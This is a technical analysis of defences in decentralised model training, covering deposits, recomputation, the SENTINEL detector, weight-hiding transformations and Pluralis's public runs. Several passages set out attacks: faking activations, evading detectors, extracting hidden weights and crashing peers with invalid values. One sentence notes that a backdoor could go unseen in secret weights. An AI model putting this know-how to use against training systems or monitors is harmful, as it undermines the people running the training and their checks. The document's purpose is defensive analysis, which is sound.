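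Checking trusted peers less often makes the problem worse. If the organisers reduce the chance of catching each false result from 5% to 0.5%, the minimum penalty that deters a peer from cheating to save one cent rises from 20 cents to $2. A peer's reputation would have to be worth ten times as much to justify the lighter checks.

A peer with a bad record can rejoin under a new name, which is worthwhile unless newcomers are worse off than established peers. Agora's catch-up period would delay a banned attacker's return, but an attacker could prepare spare identities in advance. Gensyn also points out that a new reputation system needs either extra verification of new providers or referrals from an initial group that everyone already trusts.

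The organisers could hold back newcomers' early pay as a deposit. Newcomers wouldn't need cash to join, and a peer that earned $29 a day would have about $200 at stake after a week. The organisers would check each peer heavily at first and less as its withheld pay grew. If cheating saved the peer one cent per microbatch and penalties were immediate, they would need to catch 10% of false results when it had 10 cents at stake, and 1% when it had a dollar. This only works in projects that pay their contributors.

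### What projects had running in 2026

According to Gensyn, Verde is already in use in Judge, its product for verifying evaluations made by AI models. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes the wider network as a way to settle bets with AI judgements that anyone can rerun with identical results. That is the token project's own description, and neither use involves training a model in stages. In its summary, *Verde*, Gensyn also suggests that the referee could be a program on a blockchain or a jury of verifiers. Arun and colleagues had not yet built the blockchain version, because Ethereum's system for running such programs has no native support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use. A jury would need most of its verifiers to be honest.

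Macrocosmos, a company that builds on the Bittensor blockchain, trains models in stages with a system called IOTA. Bittensor pays the contributors, called miners, in its own token. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), the system splits a model's layers among miners in a SWARM-type design and pays them in proportion to the work that validators measure. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating* (mid-2025), a validator follows a particular miner, reruns part of its training and checks its forward and backward passes. This is random rechecking with pay as the incentive. If a cheating miner risks only its pay, the deterrence condition still applies, with the pay at risk in place of the deposit.

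The TAO Daily, an outlet that promotes Bittensor, reported in February 2026 that Macrocosmos had opened its Train at Home app to anyone with a Mac. Supporting Macs makes the checks harder, because a validator on different hardware would need either a tolerance for rounding differences or operators that round identically on both machines. In mid-2026, Macrocosmos announced in *Orion-100B* an early training run of a 100-billion-parameter model in 16 stages, at about 65% of data-centre speed. Macrocosmos has a commercial interest in these figures, and nobody appears to have confirmed them independently. The run used single 80 GB A100 cards, which are data-centre hardware, so it is weak evidence about home computers.

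0G Labs (2026), another company with its own blockchain, claimed in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with pipeline parallelism in July 2025. It announced that it would retrain the model publicly and verify the training with trusted execution environments. These sealed processors could attest that a stage peer ran the agreed program, with no need to repeat the work or require a deposit. Gensyn, which sells a competing method, objects that most GPUs lack the feature and that researchers found vulnerabilities in early versions. The press release reports no test with dishonest participants.

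There appears to be no published case of a project that trains in stages taking a peer's deposit for sending a false activation.

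## Unextractable Protocol Models: hiding weights from the peers who must check them

Paying contributors and rechecking their work cost money, and a project that gives its model away has no obvious way to raise it. Pluralis wants to charge for use of the finished model and share the income among the people whose machines trained it. According to Pluralis' *A Third Path*, this only works if no participant can obtain the full weights, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying or sell access for less. The code and the training text can still be public.

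Splitting a model into stages hides most of it from each peer at any given moment, but a peer that keeps rejoining under new names can collect the model piece by piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to make pieces collected at different times useless when combined.

The risk they address is real. Suppose a model has $S$ stages with $R$ replicas each, an attacker controls a share $p$ of the available machines, and the organisers fill all places at random at every time step. After $T$ steps, the chance that the attacker has held every stage at least once is

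$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S .$$

With 16 stages and eight replicas of each, an attacker who controls one machine in a thousand has an even chance of collecting every stage's weights after about 400 draws. Real peers keep a stage for longer than one step, which slows the collection but doesn't stop it. Early in training, pieces collected weeks apart don't fit together because the weights are changing quickly. That protection fades as the weights change more slowly, and disappears once training ends.

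### Transformations that cancel between stages

Say the last thing stage A does is multiply a row of numbers $x$ by a weight matrix $V$, and the first thing stage B does is multiply the result by a weight matrix $U$. Now take any invertible matrix $T$. Because $TT^{-1}$ is the identity,

$$xVU = x\,(VT)\,(T^{-1}U) .$$

If stage A replaces $V$ with $VT$ and stage B replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$, the model's output stays the same. Only the activations between the two stages change. As an example, let

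$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stages apply $T_1$ first and $T_2$ some time later.

| Time | Stage A sends | Stage B's weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (5, 10) | (2, 1) | 20 |
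| After the first change | (−5, 10) | (0.4, 2.2) | 20 |
| After the second change | (−10, −5) | (−2.2, 0.4) | 20 |

A thief who copied stage A at the start and stage B after the second change would get 5 × (−2.2) + 10 × 0.4 = −7. To make the two copies work together, the thief would need the product $T_1T_2$, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In their protocol, stage A generates each matrix and sends it to stage B, then both build it into their weights and delete it. A peer that joined stage B in time for the second change knows $T_2$ but not $T_1$. Newcomers must also wait two time steps before they get a stage, so that nobody can hold neighbouring stages at consecutive steps.

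Transformer layers make the scheme stronger. Each layer adds its input to its output, and both must be in the same coordinates for the sum to make sense. Long and colleagues therefore insert an extra matrix on the path that carries the input past the layer. It depends on the transformations at both ends of the stage, so a thief can't match up the stages one pair at a time. All the stages have to come from the same three consecutive time steps, and the chance of this happening within $T$ steps is about

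$$(T-2)\,(3pR)^S .$$

With 16 stages and eight replicas, the exact version of this formula gives an attacker with 1% of the machines a chance of about one in 50 billion for each set of three steps. With 5% of the machines, the chance is one in 250.

### Overheads and the choice of optimizer

Long and colleagues report that applying a new transformation every 30 seconds while serving a one-billion-parameter Llama model added 3% to delay, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to GPU memory. In training, a new transformation every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and under 1% to memory. All the experiments ran on single machines, so none of these figures was measured over a real network.

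The traffic figure would probably be higher for Pluralis's compressed models. A transformation for Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, or about 105 MB at four bytes each, which is roughly as much data as 130 compressed passages. Changing it every 30 seconds would use more than a quarter of a 100 Mbps connection, though changing it every 100 training steps would add very little traffic.

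Rounding errors build up because each change multiplies the weights. With 32-bit weights, the model's perplexity after 10,000 changes was within 0.01 of its original value, but with 16-bit weights the model became unusable. Keeping a high-precision copy on disk and transforming that copy instead solved the problem. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take about three and a half days.

Training also worked as long as the matrices were orthogonal, meaning that they only rotated or reflected the activations, as both matrices in the example do. Three GPT-2 models trained with such matrices on 1.9 billion tokens ended within 0.01 of the loss they reached without transformations. When the matrices also stretched the activations by up to about 10%, the largest model ended at a loss of 4.48 instead of 3.16.

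The optimizer is a bigger obstacle for existing systems. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and squaring loses the sign. Gradients of (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have squares of (9, 16). Multiplying the gradients by $T_1$ gives (−1.4, 4.8) and (5, 0), whose squares differ, so an optimizer that stored only (9, 16) can't compute the new values. Long and colleagues used Muon, which doesn't store squares. Avraham and colleagues describe these models as an extension of their approach, but their own run used AdamW, so the published scheme would not have worked in that run without changing the optimizer.

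### What a thief can still do

The most direct attack is to solve for the bridge matrix. If the same text passes a boundary before and after several changes, the two sets of activations satisfy $X' = X\hat{T}$, where $\hat{T}$ is the bridge matrix. An attacker with enough independent rows can calculate $\hat{T}$. For activations 2,048 numbers wide, that takes at least 2,048 tokens.

Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same text is very unlikely to reach the thief twice. That is convincing for training, where the text is new and the weights keep changing, but less so for a finished model, because the thief could also be a paying customer. A customer can send the same prompts on different days until the route includes a peer they control, which takes about eight attempts with eight equally fast replicas. The peer could also recognise the prompts, since orthogonal matrices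 preserve the length of each token's vector and the angles between vectors. This attack is an inference from the method, and nobody appears to have tried it.

An attacker can also force a match by controlling a peer at an earlier stage and having it send the same made-up activations both times. To defend against this, Long and colleagues propose comparing each peer's activations with those from earlier steps and from other replicas, and expelling peers whose output looks wrong. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends partly on a detector like SENTINEL.

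The thief can also join the mismatched pieces and retrain the result. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, with a mismatch at every layer boundary. The stitched model started at a perplexity above 60,000, no better than random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%. They argue that no likely group of thieves could afford even 10% of the cost of training a very large model.

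That test probably overstates how much work a thief would need to do against a real system. Agora's model has only seven stages, so the stolen pieces would have six mismatched joins, and the layers inside each stage would still match. Repairing the joins exactly takes one matrix each, about 157 million numbers in total at Agora's width, or 2% of the model. A thief could freeze the stolen layers and train only those matrices. Long and colleagues report no such attack. It might fail, because the output won't make sense until all six matrices are right, but it is the easiest attack to rule out and deserves a test.

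### Why checking and secrecy pull apart

To calculate the odds of theft, Long and colleagues assume that some form of work verification already ensures that peers send valid activations. Recomputation is the most reliable form, and there is a simple argument that it can't coexist with secret weights:

- Recomputing a stage's output requires the stage's weights.
- Catching cheats at every stage requires checkers with access to every stage.
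- A party with access to every stage can assemble the model.

A Verde-style referee could settle a dispute over one entry of a matrix product with only one row of activations and one column of weights, a few thousand numbers in Agora's case. But a second party must first redo the whole stage to discover the dispute, and ordinary recomputation needs the stage's weights.

Checkers don't need wide access if they are replicas of the stage they check, because they already hold its weights and learn nothing new. Every stage can be checked this way without any checker seeing more than one. Lu and colleagues' duplication scheme exposes more of the model, because each machine also holds its neighbour's layers. Eight well-placed peers could then hold all the weights of a 16-stage model.

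A roaming checker is even worse, because if it picks one of 16 stages at random for each check, it will have downloaded all of them after about 54 checks on average. An attacker can get the same result with several identities that each check a different stage. Changing the transformations helps only if they change faster than the checker moves between stages. If they change every 100 of Agora's training steps, or roughly every 80 minutes, a checker that needs 13 minutes per download could collect six matching stages between changes, and a few accomplices could collect the rest.

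Transformations keep a thief who works slowly and alone from combining pieces from every stage into a model, but they do nothing against a group that holds all the stages at once. The defences described earlier have to survive large groups of colluders. If one party controls a quarter of the peers in a 16-stage swarm with eight replicas per stage, and the organisers place peers at random, there is an 18% chance that the party has a peer at every stage. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests, every untrusted stage contained two or three attackers. If they had all worked for one party, that party would already have had the weights of all those stages.

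Adding replicas makes this worse. With the roughly 60 replicas per stage that the honest-majority lemma requires, the same quarter of the peers is practically certain to include one at every stage. Long and colleagues note that their odds hold only if the number of replicas stays small. A swarm large enough for reliable votes can't keep its weights from a coalition of that size.

Organisers can hold some stages themselves, as Pluralis does with the first and last stages in Agora. The coalition would then have to train replacements for the missing layers. Long and colleagues mention this attack but don't measure its cost.

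Secrecy also makes it harder to examine the model after training. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights. They suggest that a range of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, but such monitoring could easily miss a backdoor.

### Detectors and votes in changing coordinates

The same eight researchers wrote the SENTINEL and Unextractable Protocol Models papers, but no published test appears to combine the two. What follows is inferred from how each one works.

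SENTINEL compares activations with a stored average, mostly position by position. In the matrix example, suppose the stored average at the boundary is (5, 10). After the first change, an honest peer sends (−5, 10) for the same text. The average gap jumps from 0 to 5, and one of the two signs flips. In a real model with thousands of positions, about half the signs would flip, and the detector would flag every honest replica at once.

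SENTINEL discards flags when more than half of a stage's replicas trigger them, so it wouldn't ban anyone, but it would also miss any real attacker in that step. Even if the average then starts adapting to the new coordinates, a tenth of its old content remains after 22 steps. With a change every 100 steps, the detector would be unreliable for perhaps a fifth of the run. Stage peers apply the transformations themselves, so an attacker would know when to cheat.

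The natural fix is to transform the stored average too. This gives exactly the right average, because the average of transformed vectors is the transformed average. However, the transform can change some of the distances. If an honest peer's output is (6, 11) and the average is (5, 10), the mean gap is 1. $T_1$ maps these to (−5.2, 11.4) and (−5, 10), and the mean gap becomes 0.8. Euclidean distance stays the same, but SENTINEL's thresholds for the other measures would need to be somewhat looser.

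The fix also requires the trainer nodes to know every transformation matrix. A trainer that kept them all could undo the scheme with an accomplice who slowly collected stages. Withholding the matrices from the trainers would not help much, since a trainer could send the same passage just before and after a change and solve for the matrix. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends on honest trainer nodes, as SENTINEL does.

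A detector could instead work without knowing the transformations, by using only quantities that orthogonal matrices preserve, such as the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them. But reversing every sign is itself an orthogonal transformation, so this detector would miss one of the attacks in SENTINEL's tests.

Votes between replicas are easier to keep working. If all replicas of a stage use the same matrix at the same time, their outputs are in the same coordinates and the trainer can compare them as before. The comparison fails if one replica computes its output before the matrix changes and another does so after, so every result needs a label with its time step. Rechecking earlier work is harder because the peers have deleted the matrices that connect the old coordinates to the current ones. A replica would have to keep a copy of its old weights until the dispute period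 ended.

The transformations also give a malicious peer something new to falsify. In the example, suppose stage A tells stage B to apply the first change but doesn't apply it to its own weights. Stage A still sends (5, 10), stage B's weights are now (0.4, 2.2), and the output is 24 instead of 20. This error stays in stage B's weights, unlike a false activation. All replicas of a stage in a swarm must use the same matrix, so the peer that generates it could mislead all of them. The trainer could catch this by comparing the loss on one passage before and after each change.

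### Checks that don't spread the weights

Replicas of the same stage can already check each other's work, which fits Long and colleagues' advice to keep each machine at one stage and use replicas to look for malicious activity. Checking all the work halves the swarm's throughput, and rechecking a random 5% of it reduces throughput by about 5%, but neither helps at a stage that colluders control.

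Statistical checks at the boundary need no weights and little compute, and SENTINEL's test on 128 rented machines brought them closer to real use than any other method here. However, they miss subtle attacks and would need the changes described above to work alongside transformations.

Trusted hardware could let a checker move between stages without the machine's owner ever seeing the weights. The organisers would send each stage's weights, encrypted, into a trusted execution environment on the checker's machine, which would recompute a sample and report only whether the results matched. Only the checkers would need special hardware, so volunteers could keep using ordinary graphics cards, but the checks would have to allow for rounding differences between the two kinds of hardware.

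The main drawback is dependence on the manufacturer. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) objected that a handful of companies control this hardware, and estimated that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. The paper was considering international agreements on AI, where neither side may trust the other's suppliers. A volunteer project could probably accept a manufacturer's word more easily, but no published experiment shows how much overhead such checks would add in a swarm.

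Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for trusted hardware. A peer would publish a hash of its weights, then produce a proof that its output follows from those weights and the input. Anyone could verify the proof without having or learning the weights.

Generating proofs is still far too slow for routine use. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system takes just under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning a small adapter. Spread evenly over 40 layers, 15 minutes is about 22 seconds per layer, several hundred times longer than Snewin's figure for computing one layer of a somewhat smaller model, even though the proof doesn't cover the backward pass. Organisers could ask for proofs of one microbatch in 10,000, which would add a few percent to computing time, but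 deterring a peer that saved a cent per faked result would then take a deposit of over $100.

These systems also prove a fixed-point version of the calculation. Its result would not exactly match the floating-point output of an honest peer's graphics card, so the organisers would again have to choose a tolerance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check the floating-point calculation itself. The developer publishes hashes of intermediate results during training, an auditor records the traffic between machines, and the developer later proves randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would slow training by 2% to 10%, mostly because the hardware must give identical results each time. The estimate excludes proof generation. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems.

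They designed it for one company's data centre, but parts of it would suit a swarm. For example, the trainer nodes could take the auditor's place. Each peer would have to store its recent weights to answer challenges, which might take 300 GB per 100 steps for a four-layer stage. A proof hides the weights from the checker but not from the peer that holds them, so the project would still need transformations to stop peers from collecting stages. Nobody appears to have built such a proof for even one stage of a training swarm.

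## Pluralis's public training runs: which defences were in place

Pluralis has held three public runs in which strangers' machines each trained one stage of a model. Its published descriptions mention no recomputation of a peer's work and no detector on the traffic between stages. The runs relied mainly on controls over who could join and on the many machines Pluralis operated itself.

### Node0-7.5B

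The first run, in September 2025, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens. According to *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a set-up guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, anyone with a 16 GB graphics card could take part. Snewin counts 303 active participants over just over three weeks. Trainer nodes chose the routes, and newcomers copied their weights from peers already in the stage.

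Snewin writes that Node0 used "a weak form of verification", which checked the integrity of the code. Pluralis planned to add checks on each stage's work and averaging rules that can withstand Byzantine peers. Node0 also removed any peer that failed two averaging rounds in a row. That rule removes peers with bad connections, but it would not have caught a peer that sent false gradients on time.

The loss followed a centralised baseline down to 2.75, and Pluralis never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. This is good evidence that nobody ruined the run, but weak evidence on whether any peers faked a small share of the work.

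### Who could join Pluralis-8B

The second run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and covered about 500 billion tokens in 60,000 steps. For the first 5,000 steps, Pluralis ran every machine, with eight at each of the seven stages. It then opened the five middle stages to at most 60 contributors at a time. Each middle stage usually had about 16 replicas, four of which Pluralis ran.

Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200 Mbps download speed and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation cards and one data-centre model, the L40S. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, and Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, so the average operator ran about two machines.

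The cap made places scarce. The system rejected 99.98% of the 3.3 million join requests from contributors' software, mostly because the run was full. The requests came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of these had a machine admitted at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

This queue made Sybil attacks harder, though Pluralis introduced it to keep the network stable. Placing eight identities at a chosen stage would take about 40 attempts, or nearly ten days at 5.8 hours each if the attacker made them one after another. An attacker with many addresses could make the attempts in parallel, and about a fifth of the addresses that got in did so on their first request.

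### What the Authorizer checks

To join Agora, a machine first contacts the Authorizer, a central service that Pluralis runs. The Authorizer can apply four kinds of check, but a dishonest machine owner can bypass or satisfy each one.

| Check | What the Authorizer verifies | What a dishonest owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Memory, bandwidth, network delay, type of graphics card | Pass with suitable hardware, then fake the work |
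| Integrity | That the machine runs an unmodified copy of the client software | Present an unmodified copy and run another |
| Reachability | That the other peers can connect to the machine | Pass the check, since an attacker also wants connections |
| Accountability | The identity behind the machine | Return under a new identity after a ban |

The last row depends on how hard it is to get an identity. According to Pluralis's guide, *Running Agora*, contributors provide a Hugging Face access token and, optionally, an email address. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account for free.

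If a machine passes, the Authorizer assigns it to a stage that is short of machines. It also limits how quickly machines can join, because the swarm's shared directory has to reorganise for each newcomer. Newcomers download their stage's weights while they wait in the queue.

The Authorizer then gives the machine a signed credential, which ties its identity to a cryptographic key for a limited time. Peers check each other's credentials when they connect, without contacting the Authorizer again, so an outsider who skipped admission can't connect to honest peers. Pluralis can also expel a peer simply by declining to renew its credential.

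A program called the Health Monitor compares the stage each peer announces with the stage the Authorizer assigned. This should expose an attacker who joins and then tries to move to a chosen stage. In SWARM, peers could move between stages freely.

These tools let Pluralis remove a known cheat but don't help much in finding one. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a contributor's machine has joined, the operator cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work.

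### What a software check can establish

The usual way to check a program remotely is to request a hash of its files from the machine running it. But the machine's owner controls whatever computes the hash, so they can hash an untouched copy of the files while running an altered one.

Adding a random number to each request stops the owner from reusing an old answer, but an owner with the untouched files can still compute a new one. Agora's code is public, so the owner can download those files.

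Even a machine that runs the right files can produce false results. The client relies on PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and on the graphics card's driver. Without touching the client, the machine's owner could change PyTorch's matrix multiplication to return zeros, or edit the weights in memory after the program starts. Pluralis recommends running Agora in a container, which packages it with fixed software versions, but contributors may install it directly, and the owner also controls the container.

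The check is still useful against outdated software and careless changes. In the Pluralis-8B run, under 0.5% of rejected requests fell into a category that included outdated or modified clients. That figure doesn't measure how many altered clients passed. Stronger assurance would require trusted execution environments, which most volunteers' GPUs lack.

### Clipping, averaging and time limits

Some of Agora's protections against accidents, such as gradient clipping, also limit sabotage. The Pluralis-8B run clipped gradients at 0.378 ($1/\sqrt{7}$, for seven stages) in most stages and at twice that in the last.

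Clipping limits how much damage one step can do. However, each peer clips the total from all its microbatches, so when a false gradient is large, clipping also shrinks the honest ones. Suppose the honest microbatches in a step add up to a gradient of length 0.3 and a false one adds a gradient of length 30. Clipping cuts the total to 0.378, of which only about 0.004 comes from the honest microbatches.

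The weight averaging was less protected. Only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, but the published algorithm takes a weighted average without removing outliers. If 15 replicas submit 0.02 for a weight and one malicious replica submits 100, the average is 6.3. One averaging round could therefore have corrupted 5% of a stage's weights. Pluralis would have noticed the loss jump and could have gone back to a checkpoint.

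Agora's peers also shut themselves down when something goes wrong, for example after two failures in the last three averaging rounds. A malicious peer can delete this rule from its own copy of the software. The software also stops at once if a gradient contains invalid values, such as the result of dividing zero by zero. A malicious peer might therefore be able to shut down honest machines further along the pipeline by putting such values in its activations, unless the software rejects these inputs first. Nobody appears to have tested this.

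Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance* explains how the system handles peers that disconnect, time out or fall behind. Avraham and colleagues tested it by making peers hang or quit during averaging, but they did not inject any false values that arrived on time.

### What the monitors could see

During the Pluralis-8B run, each contributor's machine sent Pluralis reports of its own GPU use, network traffic and gradient sizes, all of which a dishonest owner could falsify. The training loss was more reliable because the trainer nodes sent it in signed reports. The system alerted the operators if the loss started to diverge or gradients grew too large.

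This kind of alert shows that something is wrong but not which peer caused it, and Avraham and colleagues do not describe comparing losses across peers.

Peers also reported how many samples they had processed. Each stage updated its weights when these counts totalled 2,048, so a peer that claimed too many could trigger an update before the stage had seen enough text. The stage's step count would then run ahead of the others. Pluralis recorded the gap between stages, so a large false claim would have shown up. The gap reached 540 steps by the end, which Pluralis attributed to newcomers whose samples didn't yet count.

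In May 2026, Pluralis's *Overview* listed defence against adversarial peers as future work that was "not yet implemented". The July report by Avraham and colleagues adds details of the Authorizer's software check and credentials, but still describes no check on activations.

Neither Snewin nor Avraham and colleagues report a deliberate attack on these runs. The loss in the Pluralis-8B run also stayed close to that of a centralised reference, which ran for 27,000 steps, though it was slightly higher. Avraham and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in hardware, failed averaging and turnover among peers. That is the most likely explanation, but a few peers sending zeros as activation gradients could cause a similar gap. Sending zeros did little visible harm in SENTINEL's tests.

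### Pluralis's own share of the machines

Pluralis operated all the trainer nodes. It also supplied 92% of the computing power shown in a copy of the run's dashboard from 19 May 2026. The main wave of contributors joined the next day, so this figure overstates Pluralis's share over the whole run.

Pluralis's share of the computing power can be roughly estimated from the figures Avraham and colleagues give for each stage over steps 20,000 to 30,000. The first and last stages, run only by Pluralis, had 30% of the total. Pluralis also ran a quarter of the machines in the middle stages. Its overall share was 48% if those machines were as powerful as the contributors', or 56% if they were as powerful as those in the first and last stages. Pluralis therefore probably supplied about half the computing power once the run was full.

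The trusted machines made it harder to capture a stage. With four of them among a stage's 16 replicas, attackers would need eight of the 12 places open to contributors to hold half the stage. If a quarter of the contributors were malicious and placed at random, the chance of this happening in at least one of the five middle stages would be about 1.4%, compared with 13% if all 16 places were open. However, the system didn't compare the replicas, and an honest majority helps only if it does.

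Most microbatches still passed through at least one outside contributor's machine. The share would have been 97% even if Pluralis's four replicas had handled half the traffic at each middle stage.

Pluralis also held the checkpoints from which newcomers loaded their weights. Its machines saved every stage every 500 steps, about every seven hours, so Pluralis had a recent copy to return to after an attack. Because Pluralis held every stage, it could assemble the whole model and contributors had to trust it with the result, although Avraham and colleagues claim that no single party ever holds the full weights.

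The run met most of SENTINEL's conditions. Trusted machines did the early training and ran both ends of the pipeline, and Pluralis's trainer nodes handled every activation. The main difficulty would have been the number of trainer nodes. Each of the 745 handled fewer than three of the 2,048 passages in a step, so they would have had to pool their averages to get useful statistics.

### Pluralis-13B and direct routing

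The third run, in September 2026, processed 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis describes it as a test of a new design in which peers send activations directly to each other, without trainer nodes in between.

Direct routing is faster because each microbatch makes fewer trips. In Pluralis's example with 13 stages, a forward pass takes 26 one-way trips over the internet when routed through a trainer node and 12 when routed directly. Avraham and colleagues had found that network delay held contributors back more than bandwidth did, so reducing the number of trips is sensible.

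According to Pluralis's *Training Architecture*, peers at the first stage read the training text and start each microbatch. Each peer then chooses a peer at the next stage using much the same load-balancing rule as the trainer nodes did. The last stage starts the backward pass, which returns along the same route. Peers find each other through the Metadata Store, a central service on Pluralis's own machines that verifies signed records but never handles activations.

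The Metadata Store makes it harder for a peer to write a signed record in another peer's name. In the Pluralis-8B run, any admitted peer could write to the shared directory, and the operators had to look for forged reports. A peer can still lie in its own record, for example about how many samples it has processed.

The new routing, however, removes the point where SENTINEL's trusted verifiers would run. Only the sender and the receiver see an activation, and both may be volunteers. If a stage 5 peer reports that it received −6 and the stage 4 peer reports that it sent 6, no trusted machine has a copy to check, whereas the trainer node had one under the old routing.

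The sender also chooses which peers receive its output, which the trainer node used to do. A malicious peer can now look up the next stage's peers and send false activations only to accomplices or ordinary volunteers. If Pluralis put some trusted machines at every stage to inspect what they receive, an attacker who could recognise them, perhaps from their network addresses, could send them only correct activations.

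Newcomers may also keep more of their starting weights. In the Pluralis-8B run, their 400 catch-up steps were enough to average every weight once. In the newer design, peers average 5% of their weights every five steps, so a full cycle takes 100 steps. But the sample output in the contributors' guide shows newcomers contributing fully after 70 steps. If those settings apply together, about 30% of a newcomer's weights would not have been averaged by then. This matters little if the starting weights come from Pluralis's own checkpoints, but much more if they come from another volunteer.

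Signed hashes of the activations could restore some of the lost evidence without sending traffic through trainer nodes again, if receivers rejected anything that didn't match. With 13 stages and 2,048 passages per step, hashes and signatures for both directions would total about 5 MB per step, which the Metadata Store could probably handle. A trusted replica could then recompute a random sample, provided that peers kept the activations themselves long enough. The Metadata Store could also assign each microbatch's next peer at random to stop senders from choosing colluding receivers, but the system would then be less able to give faster machines more work.
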